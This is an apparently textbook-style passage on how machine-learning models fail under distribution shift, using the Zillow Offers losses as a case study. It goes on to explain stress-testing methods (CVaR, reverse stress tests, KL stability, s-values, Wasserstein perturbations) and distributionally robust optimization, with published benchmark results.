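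Now suppose that customers avoid stores with a high figure, and the true chance is 90% minus 1.2 times the figure shown. Starting from 50%, successive rounds of retraining give 30%, 54%, 25% and 60%. A forecast of about 41% would be correct, but each round moves further away from it because customers react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which retraining converges, in which the strength of the reaction is central. The underlying puzzle is much older, and *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, starts from work that the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon did in the 1950s.

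To list the ways people might change their behaviour in response to the model, the team can ask, for each output, who would gain from a different one, which inputs that person controls, and how fast a trick for changing the output would spread. A refund loophole can go from one customer to thousands in a weekend. The company knows when to start watching for these reactions, because they begin when it launches or updates the model.

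### Zillow Offers

Outside shocks, users' reactions and a company's own choices can be hard to tell apart, even afterwards. Zillow, an American property website, started Zillow Offers in 2018. The business made cash offers to homeowners with the help of pricing algorithms, then renovated and resold the homes it bought.

On its November 2021 investor call, Zillow (2021) said that its home-flipping business had depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. The company had tested this with historical data and simulations, and aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even per home. Its average result went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304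 million, closed the business and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) put the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest.

Zillow blamed its forecasts, which had been wrong in both directions by much more than the company had thought possible, as chief executive Rich Barton told investors. He mentioned the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and an unprecedented rise in prices, but said it would be naive to expect no more such events. Even the November estimate of the coming losses was off, as Zillow later reported that it lost less on its homes in the fourth quarter than expected.

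Zillow's published accuracy figures did not measure this risk. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives its automatic valuation, the Zestimate, a median error of 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. Those figures describe estimates of individual homes' current value, but Zillow needed to forecast the prices of thousands of homes months ahead. Around the time of the closure, it was reportedly trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. If the forecasts for these homes had independent errors of typically $40,000, the errors would mostly cancel and the total would typically be off by about $3.3 million. If the whole market were 7% below forecast, the total would be off by $196 million.

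Another explanation is adverse selection, in which the sellers who accept an offer tend to be those for whom it is too generous. Suppose a company's offers are $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low, equally often, so its estimates are unbiased. Sellers know their own homes, and accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones. Out of 100 offers, the company buys 40 homes for $20,000 too much and 10 homes for $20,000 too little:

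average overpayment = (40 × $20,000 − 10 × $20,000) / 50 = $12,000

A test on all 100 offers would have shown an average error of zero. If a turbulent market doubles the errors to $40,000 and sellers accept at the same rates, the average overpayment doubles to $24,000, even though the estimates are still unbiased. Cutting every offer by $12,000 would fix the original problem only if sellers did not react. If they then accept 60% of the better offers and 5% of the worse ones, the company still overpays by about $4,900 per home.

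There is good evidence that companies like Zillow face this problem. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied instant buyers, including Zillow Offers and its competitors. These companies earned a gross return of about 5% on the homes they bought and sold. Their returns were lowest on homes that were hard to price, and they bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price. Zillow said on the call that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to it, so the sellers who accepted could differ substantially from those who didn't.

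But the study's data run from 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford GSB, so they can't show how much adverse selection contributed to the loss in 2021. A steady level of adverse selection also can't explain a swing from gain to loss within two quarters, so it must have worsened, or something else went wrong as well.

Shareholders who sued Zillow blamed its managers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022) summarised their allegations when it let most of the case proceed. They alleged that Zillow missed its buying targets in early 2021 because its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. It then started "Project Ketchup", in which managers allegedly raised offers above what the algorithm and pricing analysts had indicated, by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August. The shareholders also alleged that Zillow put pressure on its renovation contractors,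 who began to refuse jobs, and that unsold homes piled up. A 2024 ruling in the same case, reproduced in Zillow's petition to the Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026), describes increases of up to 7% and purchases that more than doubled in a single quarter.

These are allegations that the court had to assume were true at that stage, and no trial has tested them. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud and said the company had disclosed the risks of a venture that "simply did not work out", according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*), but the settlement does not establish whether the allegations are true.

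The average result per home fell by 11 to 13 percentage points between the second quarter and the forecast for the fourth. If the allegations are roughly correct, paying 4% to 8% more per home would account for about a third to three-quarters of that fall. This comparison is rough because some of the homes in the fourth-quarter forecast may not have had the increase, and because part of the increase may have corrected offers that were too low.

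The three explanations also reinforce each other. Higher offers attract more sellers whose homes are worth less than they look, and a renovation backlog means that a three-month forecast has to hold for six months. All three probably contributed, though the public record does not show how much of the loss each caused. A list of possible shifts for Zillow Offers would therefore have needed to include at least one in the housing market (a reversal in price growth) and two outside it (contractors refusing work and managers overriding the model).

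### Shifts that are not on the list

One objection to listing shifts is that the worst ones are never on the list. Few grocery companies had listed a global lockdown in 2019, and a longer list would mostly have added other shifts that didn't happen. RDM has the same problem, because its futures vary only the quantities that someone put into the simulator.

A company may not be able to predict what will cause a shift, but it can still prepare for the effects. Stock records might stop arriving because of a power cut, a cyberattack, a bankrupt supplier or a contract dispute, and an app that uses them needs roughly the same response in every case, at least for the first few hours. There are also far fewer effects than causes. A model with 12 inputs can lose one input in 12 ways and two in 66, and a team can test all 78 cases in an afternoon. The team can add a few cases that apply to almost any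 service, such as demand tripling, labels no longer arriving, or every prediction being wrong in the same direction. Zillow, for example, could have worked out how much it would lose if every home it owned sold for 7% less than forecast, without having to predict a pandemic.

Planning by effect loses some information. How long the company has to prepare depends on the cause, since a strike comes with notice and a power cut does not. The cause also determines which effects happen together. A power cut can stop the stock records, the card payments and the shoppers' phones in the same minute, and a company that tested each loss separately might have planned to use one of them as a backup for another. A short list of causes is therefore useful too, mainly for finding such combinations.

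The approach is weakest when an input keeps arriving but no longer means the same thing. A missing stock record is easy to simulate and notice, but one that looks normal could be wrong in too many ways to list if staff have had no time to update it. The team can still run crude tests, such as freezing an input at yesterday's value or shuffling it between stores, but passing them is only modest evidence that the model would cope with real errors of this kind.

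## Stress tests that search for damaging shifts

A team can test its model against each shift on its list, but the list will miss some damaging mixes of customers, products and stores. A computer can search the company's existing test data for such mixes. The search needs only the model's errors on labelled cases the model did not train on, so an outside reviewer can run it too.

### The worst-off share of cases

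Suppose the grocery company splits its test orders into ten segments of equal size, by product, store and time of day. The stock model is wrong for 4% of orders in each of nine segments and for 24% in the tenth, evening orders from small stores. Its average error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%, which looks acceptable. But a shift can change the size of the segments, and the average doesn't show how much the error could rise as a result.

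The average loss over the worst α share (CVaR) puts an upper limit on the harm. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, apply it to groups of cases:

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }

Z stands for the attributes that define the segments, and μ(Z) is the model's expected loss for cases with those attributes. The best η is a cut-off between the worst α share and the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which that share exceeds the cut-off. For the worst fifth of orders, the cut-off is 4%. The bad segment's expected loss is 20 percentage points above the cut-off, and the segment makes up a tenth of all orders, so the result is 4% + (1/0.2) × 0.1 × 20% = 14%.

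| Worst-off share of orders | Error |
|---|---|
| All | 6% |
| One third | 10% |
| One fifth | 14% |
| One tenth | 24% |

If no kind of order becomes more than five times as common as before, and the error within each segment stays the same, the error for the month can't exceed 14%, the figure for the worst fifth.

The result depends heavily on the choice of Z. If the team sorted individual orders by whether the prediction was right, the worst tenth would contain every mistake and have an error of 60%. The same would be true of any model with an average error of 6%, so the figure could not help the team choose between models. If the team split orders only by weekday, the averages would hide the bad segment. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, whose error varies across combinations of age and race in ways that can't be seen from either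 attribute alone. They suggest setting α by the smallest group that the team wants to protect, which was 5% of patients in the warfarin data.

Error estimates for small segments are also noisy. If all ten segments had a true error of 6% and the company tested 100 orders from each, the worst segment would typically show an error of about 10% by chance. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z, which pools information from similar cases. They then correct for the second model's mistakes. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) instead uses artificial test cases to measure performance in small groups. In its experiments, the largest measurement errors were smaller with artificial cases than with real test data.

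### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test starts from the failure. The company decides what error it can't accept, say anything above 10%, and looks for the smallest change that would produce it. If the bad segment's share of orders grows to p and the other nine shrink equally, the error is

24% · p + 4% · (1 − p)

The error reaches 10% at p = 30%, so the model exceeds the limit once the bad segment's share more than triples. The worst third of orders in the table also has an error of 10%, because the bad segment makes up 30% of that third.

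Few people can say in statistical units how large a shift they should prepare for, but managers can usually agree on what error is unacceptable, and buyers can judge whether evening orders from small stores might triple. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes measures that start from an unacceptable error as more intuitive than worst-case risk, because they don't require choosing the size of the uncertainty set in advance.

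With hundreds of segments, many different changes in the mix would bring the error to 10%, so "smallest" needs a definition. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For segments with old shares pᵢ and new shares qᵢ, it is

KL = Σ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The divergence is zero if nothing changes and grows as the new mix moves away from the old one. Namkoong and colleagues define a system's stability as the lowest divergence at which its expected loss reaches the limit. The mix that achieves this always multiplies the weight of each case by exp(λ × loss), with λ just large enough to reach the limit, so the computer only has to search for λ. In the grocery example, each order in the bad segment gets 3.9 times the weight of an order outside it, and the stability is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9)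 = 0.154.

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) convert the divergence to a scale from 0 to 1 by taking exp(−KL). They designed the score for statistical estimates, such as the slope of a regression line, to measure how small a shift could change the estimate's sign. A score near 1 means a tiny shift would be enough. In one of their examples, the four small data sets of Anscombe's quartet have nearly identical fitted lines and p-values, but their s-values range from 0 to 0.63.

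The same formula works for a model's error if the quantity that changes sign is the error minus the limit. The grocery model then scores exp(−0.154) = 0.86. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating scores above 0.6 as a warning, but say the threshold should depend on the shifts people expect. In this example, a score of 0.6 corresponds to the bad segment growing from 10% to 50% of orders. A company confident that the segment will stay below 25% can accept the model despite its score of 0.86.

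Namkoong and colleagues checked their measure against real changes over time in a US health survey. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether people on low incomes had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. To calculate the stability scores, they let only a few attributes shift, such as employment and the number of home visits by health workers, and set the error limit at 44%, about three times the normal level.

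| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |

On data from later years, the boosted trees became much less accurate, while the other two models stayed steady. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a lot over time. They also had the lowest stability score, so the score identified the model that would fail, which the 2015 test errors had not shown. But with three models, a random guess would have been right a third of the time. The sizes of the scores were less useful, since the random forest scored close to the boosted trees yet did about as well as logistic regression in later years. Namkoong and colleagues accept that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. They also prove that any estimate of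 stability becomes less accurate when the limit is far above the average loss, because a few extreme cases then determine the result.

### Restricting the search to plausible shifts

An unrestricted search can return a mix of cases that would never occur. For example, a sample of patients much older than the hospital's real ones does not help test how a diagnostic model performs when doctors change their habits. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) lets the user restrict the search. The user supplies the test data, the variables whose distribution must stay fixed, the variables whose distribution may change given the fixed ones, and the share of cases to keep. The search returns the worst sample of that size in which the fixed variables keep their original distribution, and estimates the model's loss on it.

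Subbaswamy and colleagues stress-tested a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients. Such a model can learn to rely on whether a doctor ordered a lab test, but hospitals order tests at different rates. The researchers held patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let test orders vary. As they narrowed the sample to the patients on whom the model performed worst, the share with a test rose and the model's accuracy fell. In the worst 39% of patients, 23% had a test, compared with 11% in the full data. A second hospital with similar patients also ordered the test for 23% of them, and the model's accuracy there was roughly equal to the estimate from the worst 39%.

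Evidence from a real change of conditions is rare in this field, so the match has some value. But it comes from one pair of hospitals in the same network, and a worst-case estimate would normally be too pessimistic, since a real hospital is unlikely to be the worst one possible. Li and colleagues also argue that the proof behind the estimator contains an error and that its bias correction does not work, which casts doubt on the published confidence intervals.

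Fixing some variables does not guarantee a plausible result either. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. A search for the worst 20% within each group can select only tested healthy patients and only untested sick ones, as if doctors tested every healthy patient and no sick ones.

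Thams and colleagues instead describe the change with a few parameters. In the testing example, δ₀ applies to healthy patients and δ₁ to sick ones:

new log-odds of a test = old log-odds + δ₀ (healthy) or δ₁ (sick)

Setting both to 1 raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. Everything else stays fixed, including how common the disease is and what the test results look like. The user limits the size of δ, and the distributions within that limit form a robustness set. The output is the worst δ within the limit, which a doctor can read as a testing policy, and the model's estimated loss under that policy.

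For any given δ, the computer can estimate the loss by reweighting the test data. Searching over many values this way tends to pick ones where the estimate is high by chance, so Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation:

loss at δ ≈ current loss + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The vector g and the matrix H describe how the loss responds to small changes, and both can come from the existing test data. Finding the maximum within a limit is then fast.

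The test used a classifier that guesses gender from artificial photos of faces. A generator produced the photos from attributes such as baldness and lipstick, and 31 parameters controlled how common these attributes were in different groups. Under the shifts that the quadratic search found, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, close to the predicted 86.3%. Direct reweighting found milder shifts. Accuracy under those shifts was 88.9%, well above the predicted 82.1%.

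The actual shifts in this experiment had exactly the form the method assumes, so the result shows that the search works, but not whether changes outside the experiment take that form. The approximation is also least reliable for large shifts, which is a serious weakness when preparing for abrupt ones.

### Conditions that are absent from the data

All of these searches reweight existing cases, so they cannot reveal how a model will do on kinds of cases missing from the data. With the grocery company's ten segments, no reweighting can produce an error above 24%. Suppose a lockdown creates an eleventh kind of order, on which the model is wrong 60% of the time. The overall error would reach 10% once these orders made up just 7.4% of the total. Subbaswamy and colleagues make the same point about hospitals. Data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will do in intensive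 care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

One partial answer is to change the records themselves. The Wasserstein distance between two data sets is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, counting how far each record has to move. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, replace each record x with a new record v that solves

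max over v of { loss at v − ‖v − x‖² / (2γ) }

Suppose γ is 1 and every extra hour since a shopper last found an item adds £2 to the expected loss. Moving a record by two hours adds £4 to the loss and carries a penalty of 2. A third hour would add another £2 but raise the penalty by 2.5, so the search stops at two hours. A larger γ allows bigger moves. Cheng and colleagues train a neural network to make the moves, so that it can also produce damaging versions of records it has not seen. They have tested the network only on simulated data and standard collections of small images, so there is no evidence yet that its worst cases resemble real shifts.

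*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the reverse stress test to cover both moving records and reweighting them. The user sets a penalty for each kind of change, and the search finds the combination with the lowest total penalty that brings the loss to the limit. If the penalty for moving records is infinite, the method reduces to the reweighting measures of Namkoong and colleagues and of Gupta and Rothenhäusler. The labels stay fixed in either case. The penalties have no obvious correct values, so two teams could choose different ones and reach different conclusions about the same model.

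*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) describes a simpler version. The user supplies the test data and a new average for some feature, such as age, and the method finds the closest data set with that average. For a plain average, the method adds the same amount to the feature's value in every record. Making photos of clothes brighter in this way changed almost 20% of one model's predictions, while making them darker had little effect.

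This experiment measured changed predictions rather than errors because the altered photos had no true labels. The method also does not search for the worst case, since the user chooses the feature and the direction. A short distance also does not ensure that the altered records make sense. For example, adding ten years to every age turns a 20-year-old student into a 30-year-old with the same job and education.

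The team still has to decide how far records may move. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which sets out a procedure for such tests, recommends basing the limit on past periods of stress. That could work for a shop that has been through several strikes. But *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) points out that historical data often represent adverse events poorly.

### Generated images of the same patient

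A new X-ray scanner changes an image in ways that a uniform change in brightness does not capture. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore generate an image of how the same patient would have looked on another scanner. Their generator learns how the scanner and the patient's recorded sex affect an image. Given a real X-ray, it encodes everything else, mainly the patient's anatomy, then changes the scanner or the sex and redraws the image from the same code.

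Researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one make of scanner or one sex. They measured how much each classifier's performance changed on real X-rays from the other group, matched for age and pneumonia rate, and compared this with the change on generated images and on images with simple edits, such as higher contrast or blur. They repeated the comparison on mammograms, with classifiers judging breast density on images from three unfamiliar scanners.

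| Shift | Correlation with real change, generated images | Correlation with real change, best simple edit | Generated images gave the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray, scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammogram, scanner | 0.69 | weaker | 96% |

These are good results, especially for the combined shift, but the correlation of 0.93 needs careful interpretation. Performance fell when classifiers moved to Philips scanners and rose when they moved to the other make, IDC. A method that predicted only these two directions correctly and ranked classifiers at random within each would have a rank correlation of about 0.53, and the actual figure was 0.49. The scanner experiment is therefore strong evidence that researchers can use generated images to predict whether a new scanner will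 raise or lower performance, but hardly any evidence that they can predict which classifier will perform best on it.

The method was less reliable for classifiers that moved from male to female patients, where no test consistently matched the real changes. On mammograms, it understated the drop on an older scanner, the Senograph 2000D. Its average error there was 0.031 on a 0-to-1 performance score, barely better than the best simple edit's 0.033. On another scanner, the Lorad Selenia, all five simple edits came slightly closer to the real change than the generated images. Changing the recorded sex may also alter other things that differ between male and female patients' images, such as how staff took them.

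The method's main limitation for abrupt shifts is that its generator had already trained on images, without diagnoses, from every scanner and both sexes in the study. A hospital can use the method without labelled cases from a new scanner, but it still needs images from that scanner. Stammel and colleagues therefore limit their claims to shifts represented in the generator's training data.

### Simulators and changed labels

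Simulators can produce outcomes as well as inputs for conditions that never occurred. Namkoong and colleagues used one to compare three ways of choosing the next job in a queue. Under normal conditions, a neural network trained in the simulator had the lowest average cost, at 1,869. A simple rule that weighs each job's rising cost of delay against how fast the server can finish it averaged 1,904, and first come, first served averaged 2,337. The stability scores, calculated from only the normal runs, were slightly better for the simple rule (0.236) than for the network (0.225).

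They then simulated five shifts, including a sudden rise in arrivals, and the simple rule held up much better than the network. A manager who looked only at average cost would have chosen the network. The scores correctly ranked the rule ahead of the network, but the gap of 0.011 was a poor guide to how much better the rule would perform. A real surge might also differ from the simulated one, for example if impatient customers submit the same job twice.

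Generated X-rays cannot test for a concept shift, because each one keeps the original patient's diagnosis. The grocery company can test for one, such as hoarding, by editing the labels in its old data. If the right answer flips for a random share f of orders, the model's error becomes

6% · (1 − f) + 94% · f

This reaches 10% when f is only 4.5%. Hoarding is not random, so a more realistic test marks all flour, pasta and rice in large stores as missing and rescores the model's old predictions.

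## Training models to withstand the worst case

When a stress test finds a damaging shift, the grocery company can try to train a model that copes with it better. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) makes the search for damaging shifts part of training. It looks for the model with the lowest worst-case risk:

min over f of { max over Q in U of R(f, Q) }

As before, U is the uncertainty set and R(f, Q) is the expected loss of model f under the distribution Q.

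### How the algorithm works

DRO algorithms for neural networks typically alternate between two steps thousands of times. The inner step gives more weight to the cases or groups on which the model currently has a high loss, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version for groups that the user names in advance, known as group DRO. Its inner step is

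new weight = old weight × exp(s × the group's loss), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

where s controls how fast the weights change. Suppose the stock model has a loss of 0.2 on daytime orders and 1.2 on evening orders from small stores, and each group starts with a weight of 50%. With s at 0.5, the evening group's weight rises to 62% after one round. If the losses did not change, it would reach 73% after two.

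Meanwhile, the outer step changes the model to do better on evening orders. If the two losses become equal, the weights on the two groups stop changing. If evening orders stay harder however the model changes, their weight approaches 100%, and the algorithm will give up a lot of daytime accuracy for a little evening accuracy. This is a bad tradeoff if evening outcomes are unpredictable, a problem that minimax regret addresses.

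Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which focused on the group with the highest loss at each round, was unstable in some settings. Their version changes the group weights gradually, and its running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, give another reason to change the weights gradually. Early in training, a high loss may only mean that the model has not learned those cases yet. They add a penalty that grows as the group weights move away from their starting values, which keeps all the weight from going to one group.

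### What each uncertainty set assumes

The inner step can only produce distributions inside the uncertainty set, so choosing the set means making an assumption about the coming shift.

A divergence-based set assumes that the future will be a reweighted version of the past. Duchi and Namkoong include every reweighting within a limit ρ, the radius of the set. One of the measures they use is the chi-squared divergence. For cases with old shares pᵢ and new shares qᵢ, the set contains every mix that satisfies

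½ · Σ pᵢ · (qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ

In the stress tests, nine of the ten equal segments have an error of 4% and one has an error of 24%. With ρ at 0.02, the worst mix in the set raises the bad segment's share of orders from 10% to 16% and the overall error from 6% to 7.2%. With ρ at 0.5, they rise to 40% and 12%. With ρ at 4.5, the set includes a month in which every order comes from the bad segment.

If the algorithm reweights individual orders instead of segments, it also gives more weight to orders that look hard only because a shopper tapped "not found" by mistake. Feoktistov and colleagues warn that using the exact worst-case weights can make a model fit such outliers.

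Using a Wasserstein set means assuming that new cases will lie close to old ones by some measure of distance. The set's radius r limits how far the records can move on average, so the set can include kinds of cases that the data lack. Duchi and Namkoong object that the resulting optimization problems are hard to solve except in special cases.

The set can also have no effect. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, note that with one common Wasserstein distance and no further restrictions, a newspaper seller should order exactly what ordinary training recommends. When missed sales cost more than unsold papers, the worst shift is a rise in demand far beyond any order. This shift adds the same amount to the loss of every order, so the best order stays the same.

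Group DRO assumes that the mix of groups may change in any way while the cases within each group stay the same. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients grouped by which combination of medical tests they have had. The training data reflect how often doctors ordered each combination, which can change with clinical practice. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's practice problems by difficulty.

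Plain group DRO has no radius, because its uncertainty set contains every possible mix of the groups. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) describes two adjustments: a penalty that can keep the group weights closer to equal, and a separate radius for each group that can allow for changes within that group.

### Results on named groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photos, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show one on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the misleading clue.

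At first, group DRO barely improved on ordinary training. On CelebA, both scored 41.1% on the worst group. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the rare groups, so every group's training loss was close to zero and the inner step had almost no loss to act on. The networks did badly on the rare groups only when tested on new photos. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that a low training loss on minority groups does not guarantee accuracy on new cases.

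The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large parameters much more heavily than usual. The table gives accuracy on new cases after tuning. "Upweighting" means ordinary training that samples every group equally often.

| Task | Average: ordinary | Average: upweighting | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: upweighting | Worst group: group DRO |
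|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points while lowering average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5. On the two image tasks, upweighting achieved more than 85% of the gain without an inner step. It failed on MultiNLI, where it seems to have emphasised the rarest group too much and reduced performance on the others.

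These tasks suit the method unusually well because the researchers knew which clue was misleading, labelled every training example with its group, and measured success on the same groups. A company facing a natural shift often has none of these advantages.

### Tests on natural shifts

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) ran the first large comparison on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like the grocery company's order records, in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. In each task, they trained models on data from some groups or places and tested them on data from others. They compared 19 methods, including three forms of DRO, and made 100 tuning attempts for each.

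The best tuned tree models (which combine many small decision trees) lost between 1.25 and 34.5 points of accuracy under the shift. The smallest loss was for predicting income in a new region, and the largest was for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer their next question correctly. No method consistently beat the tree models. The robust methods tended to have smaller gaps between normal and shifted accuracy, but only because their normal accuracy was lower. If one model falls from 85% to 75% and another from 80% to 75%, the second has half the gap but is no more accurate in the new conditions.

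Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks on which tuned standard models lost accuracy, which left the robust methods plenty of room to do better. Two other choices worked against those methods. The DRO versions used plain neural networks instead of trees, and the researchers selected each method's settings by its accuracy in normal conditions, which tends to favour the least cautious version. The second choice is realistic, because a company preparing for an unseen shift might have to select settings the same way.

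In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a testbed called WhyShift from US census, traffic accident and taxi data, and divided each loss of accuracy between covariate shift and concept shift. Concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of conditions where accuracy fell by more than 8 points.

In August 2025 Liu and colleagues published a larger revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, which covered 8 datasets, 172 pairs of conditions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Concept shifts were again the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. For DRO, the type of underlying model and the tuning affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did. A team may therefore gain more from improving its underlying model than from refining its uncertainty set.

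The two projects disagree about how well accuracy in normal conditions predicts accuracy after a shift. Gardner and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.81, but they pooled 15 tasks, which can inflate the correlation because some tasks are easier than others in any conditions. Liu and colleagues looked within single pairs of conditions and found that the relation ranged from strong to almost absent, so a company can't count on its best everyday model also being the best one in a crisis. Normal accuracy explained 84% of the variation in shifted accuracy when they changed only the mix of ages, but 4% when they moved a model of traffic accidents from California to Oregon.

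Both testbeds mostly cover differences between places or groups of people. They include few changes over time and no sudden breaks, so they provide only indirect evidence of how models would perform during a lockdown or a strike.

### Why the uncertainty set misses real shifts

The prevalence of concept shift helps to explain these results. Suppose the grocery company runs group DRO with groups defined by store size and time of day. The model is then trained to withstand a month in which every order comes from small stores in the evening. The company gives up accuracy in every normal month to prepare for this one, which will never happen, and still has no protection against hoarding, because hoarding changes the outcomes within a group.

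Reweighting individual orders can in principle imitate a concept shift, by giving more weight to the few past orders for which flour was missing at noon. But the worst-case weighting favors whichever orders the model currently gets wrong, and missing flour may account for only a tiny share of those errors. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that DRO does not necessarily beat ordinary training when the actual shift is not the worst case.

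Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause many concept shifts in tabular data, and one of their examples suggests a different remedy, adding those variables. They trained a model on data from Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. When they added a variable for how well each person speaks English, accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 79.7%. Much of the apparent change in the relation between inputs and income therefore came from leaving out English proficiency.

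They present this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis. They used data from Puerto Rico to study where the relation had changed. A company has no such data on the first day of a shift, but it can ask in advance which unrecorded quantity would matter most in each scenario on its list.

### Tabular foundation models

The comparisons so far predate the newest tabular models. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones, and predicts the outcome for a new row by comparing it with labelled rows the user supplies. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, added DRO to one of these models, TabPFN. They changed only 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the total, which control how heavily the model weights each labelled row. Their method forms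 its own groups by clustering similar rows, so it does not need named groups.

Each cell below gives the mean accuracy over groups, followed by the accuracy on the worst group. The income columns use US census data from three states, and the model is tested either on the state it was trained on or on another.

| Method | Five datasets | Income, same state | Income, new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 72.88 / 46.03 | 79.13 / 66.05 | 78.15 / 64.33 |
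| TabPFN | 73.75 / 47.94 | 79.64 / 66.80 | 78.15 / 64.17 |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.89 / 48.00 | 79.80 / 67.47 | 78.11 / 64.34 |
| TabPFN, group DRO | 79.31 / 72.57 | 79.21 / 71.06 | 78.54 / 68.32 |

Using the newer model alone barely improved accuracy on the worst group, but adding DRO raised it by almost 25 points on the five datasets. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned five different parts of TabPFN, each with an ordinary and a robust objective, and the robust one was 20 to 25 points better every time. This is good evidence that the objective caused the improvement.

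On the income data, the gains were only about 4 points, and in one state, Massachusetts, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9% and mean accuracy from 83.0% to 80.0%. A second version, which used a different uncertainty set, did better in new states, with a worst-group accuracy of 71.9%, but it also lowered accuracy in Massachusetts.

Mean accuracy on the five datasets rose, but this mean counts every group equally, however rare, so accuracy on the usual mix of cases may still have fallen. For example, if two common groups make up 90% of cases and each loses 5 points of accuracy, while two rare groups each gain 25, the mean over groups rises by 10 points but accuracy on the usual mix falls by 2. Each group is also defined by both an attribute and a right answer, so part of the gain may come from predicting the rarer answer more often.

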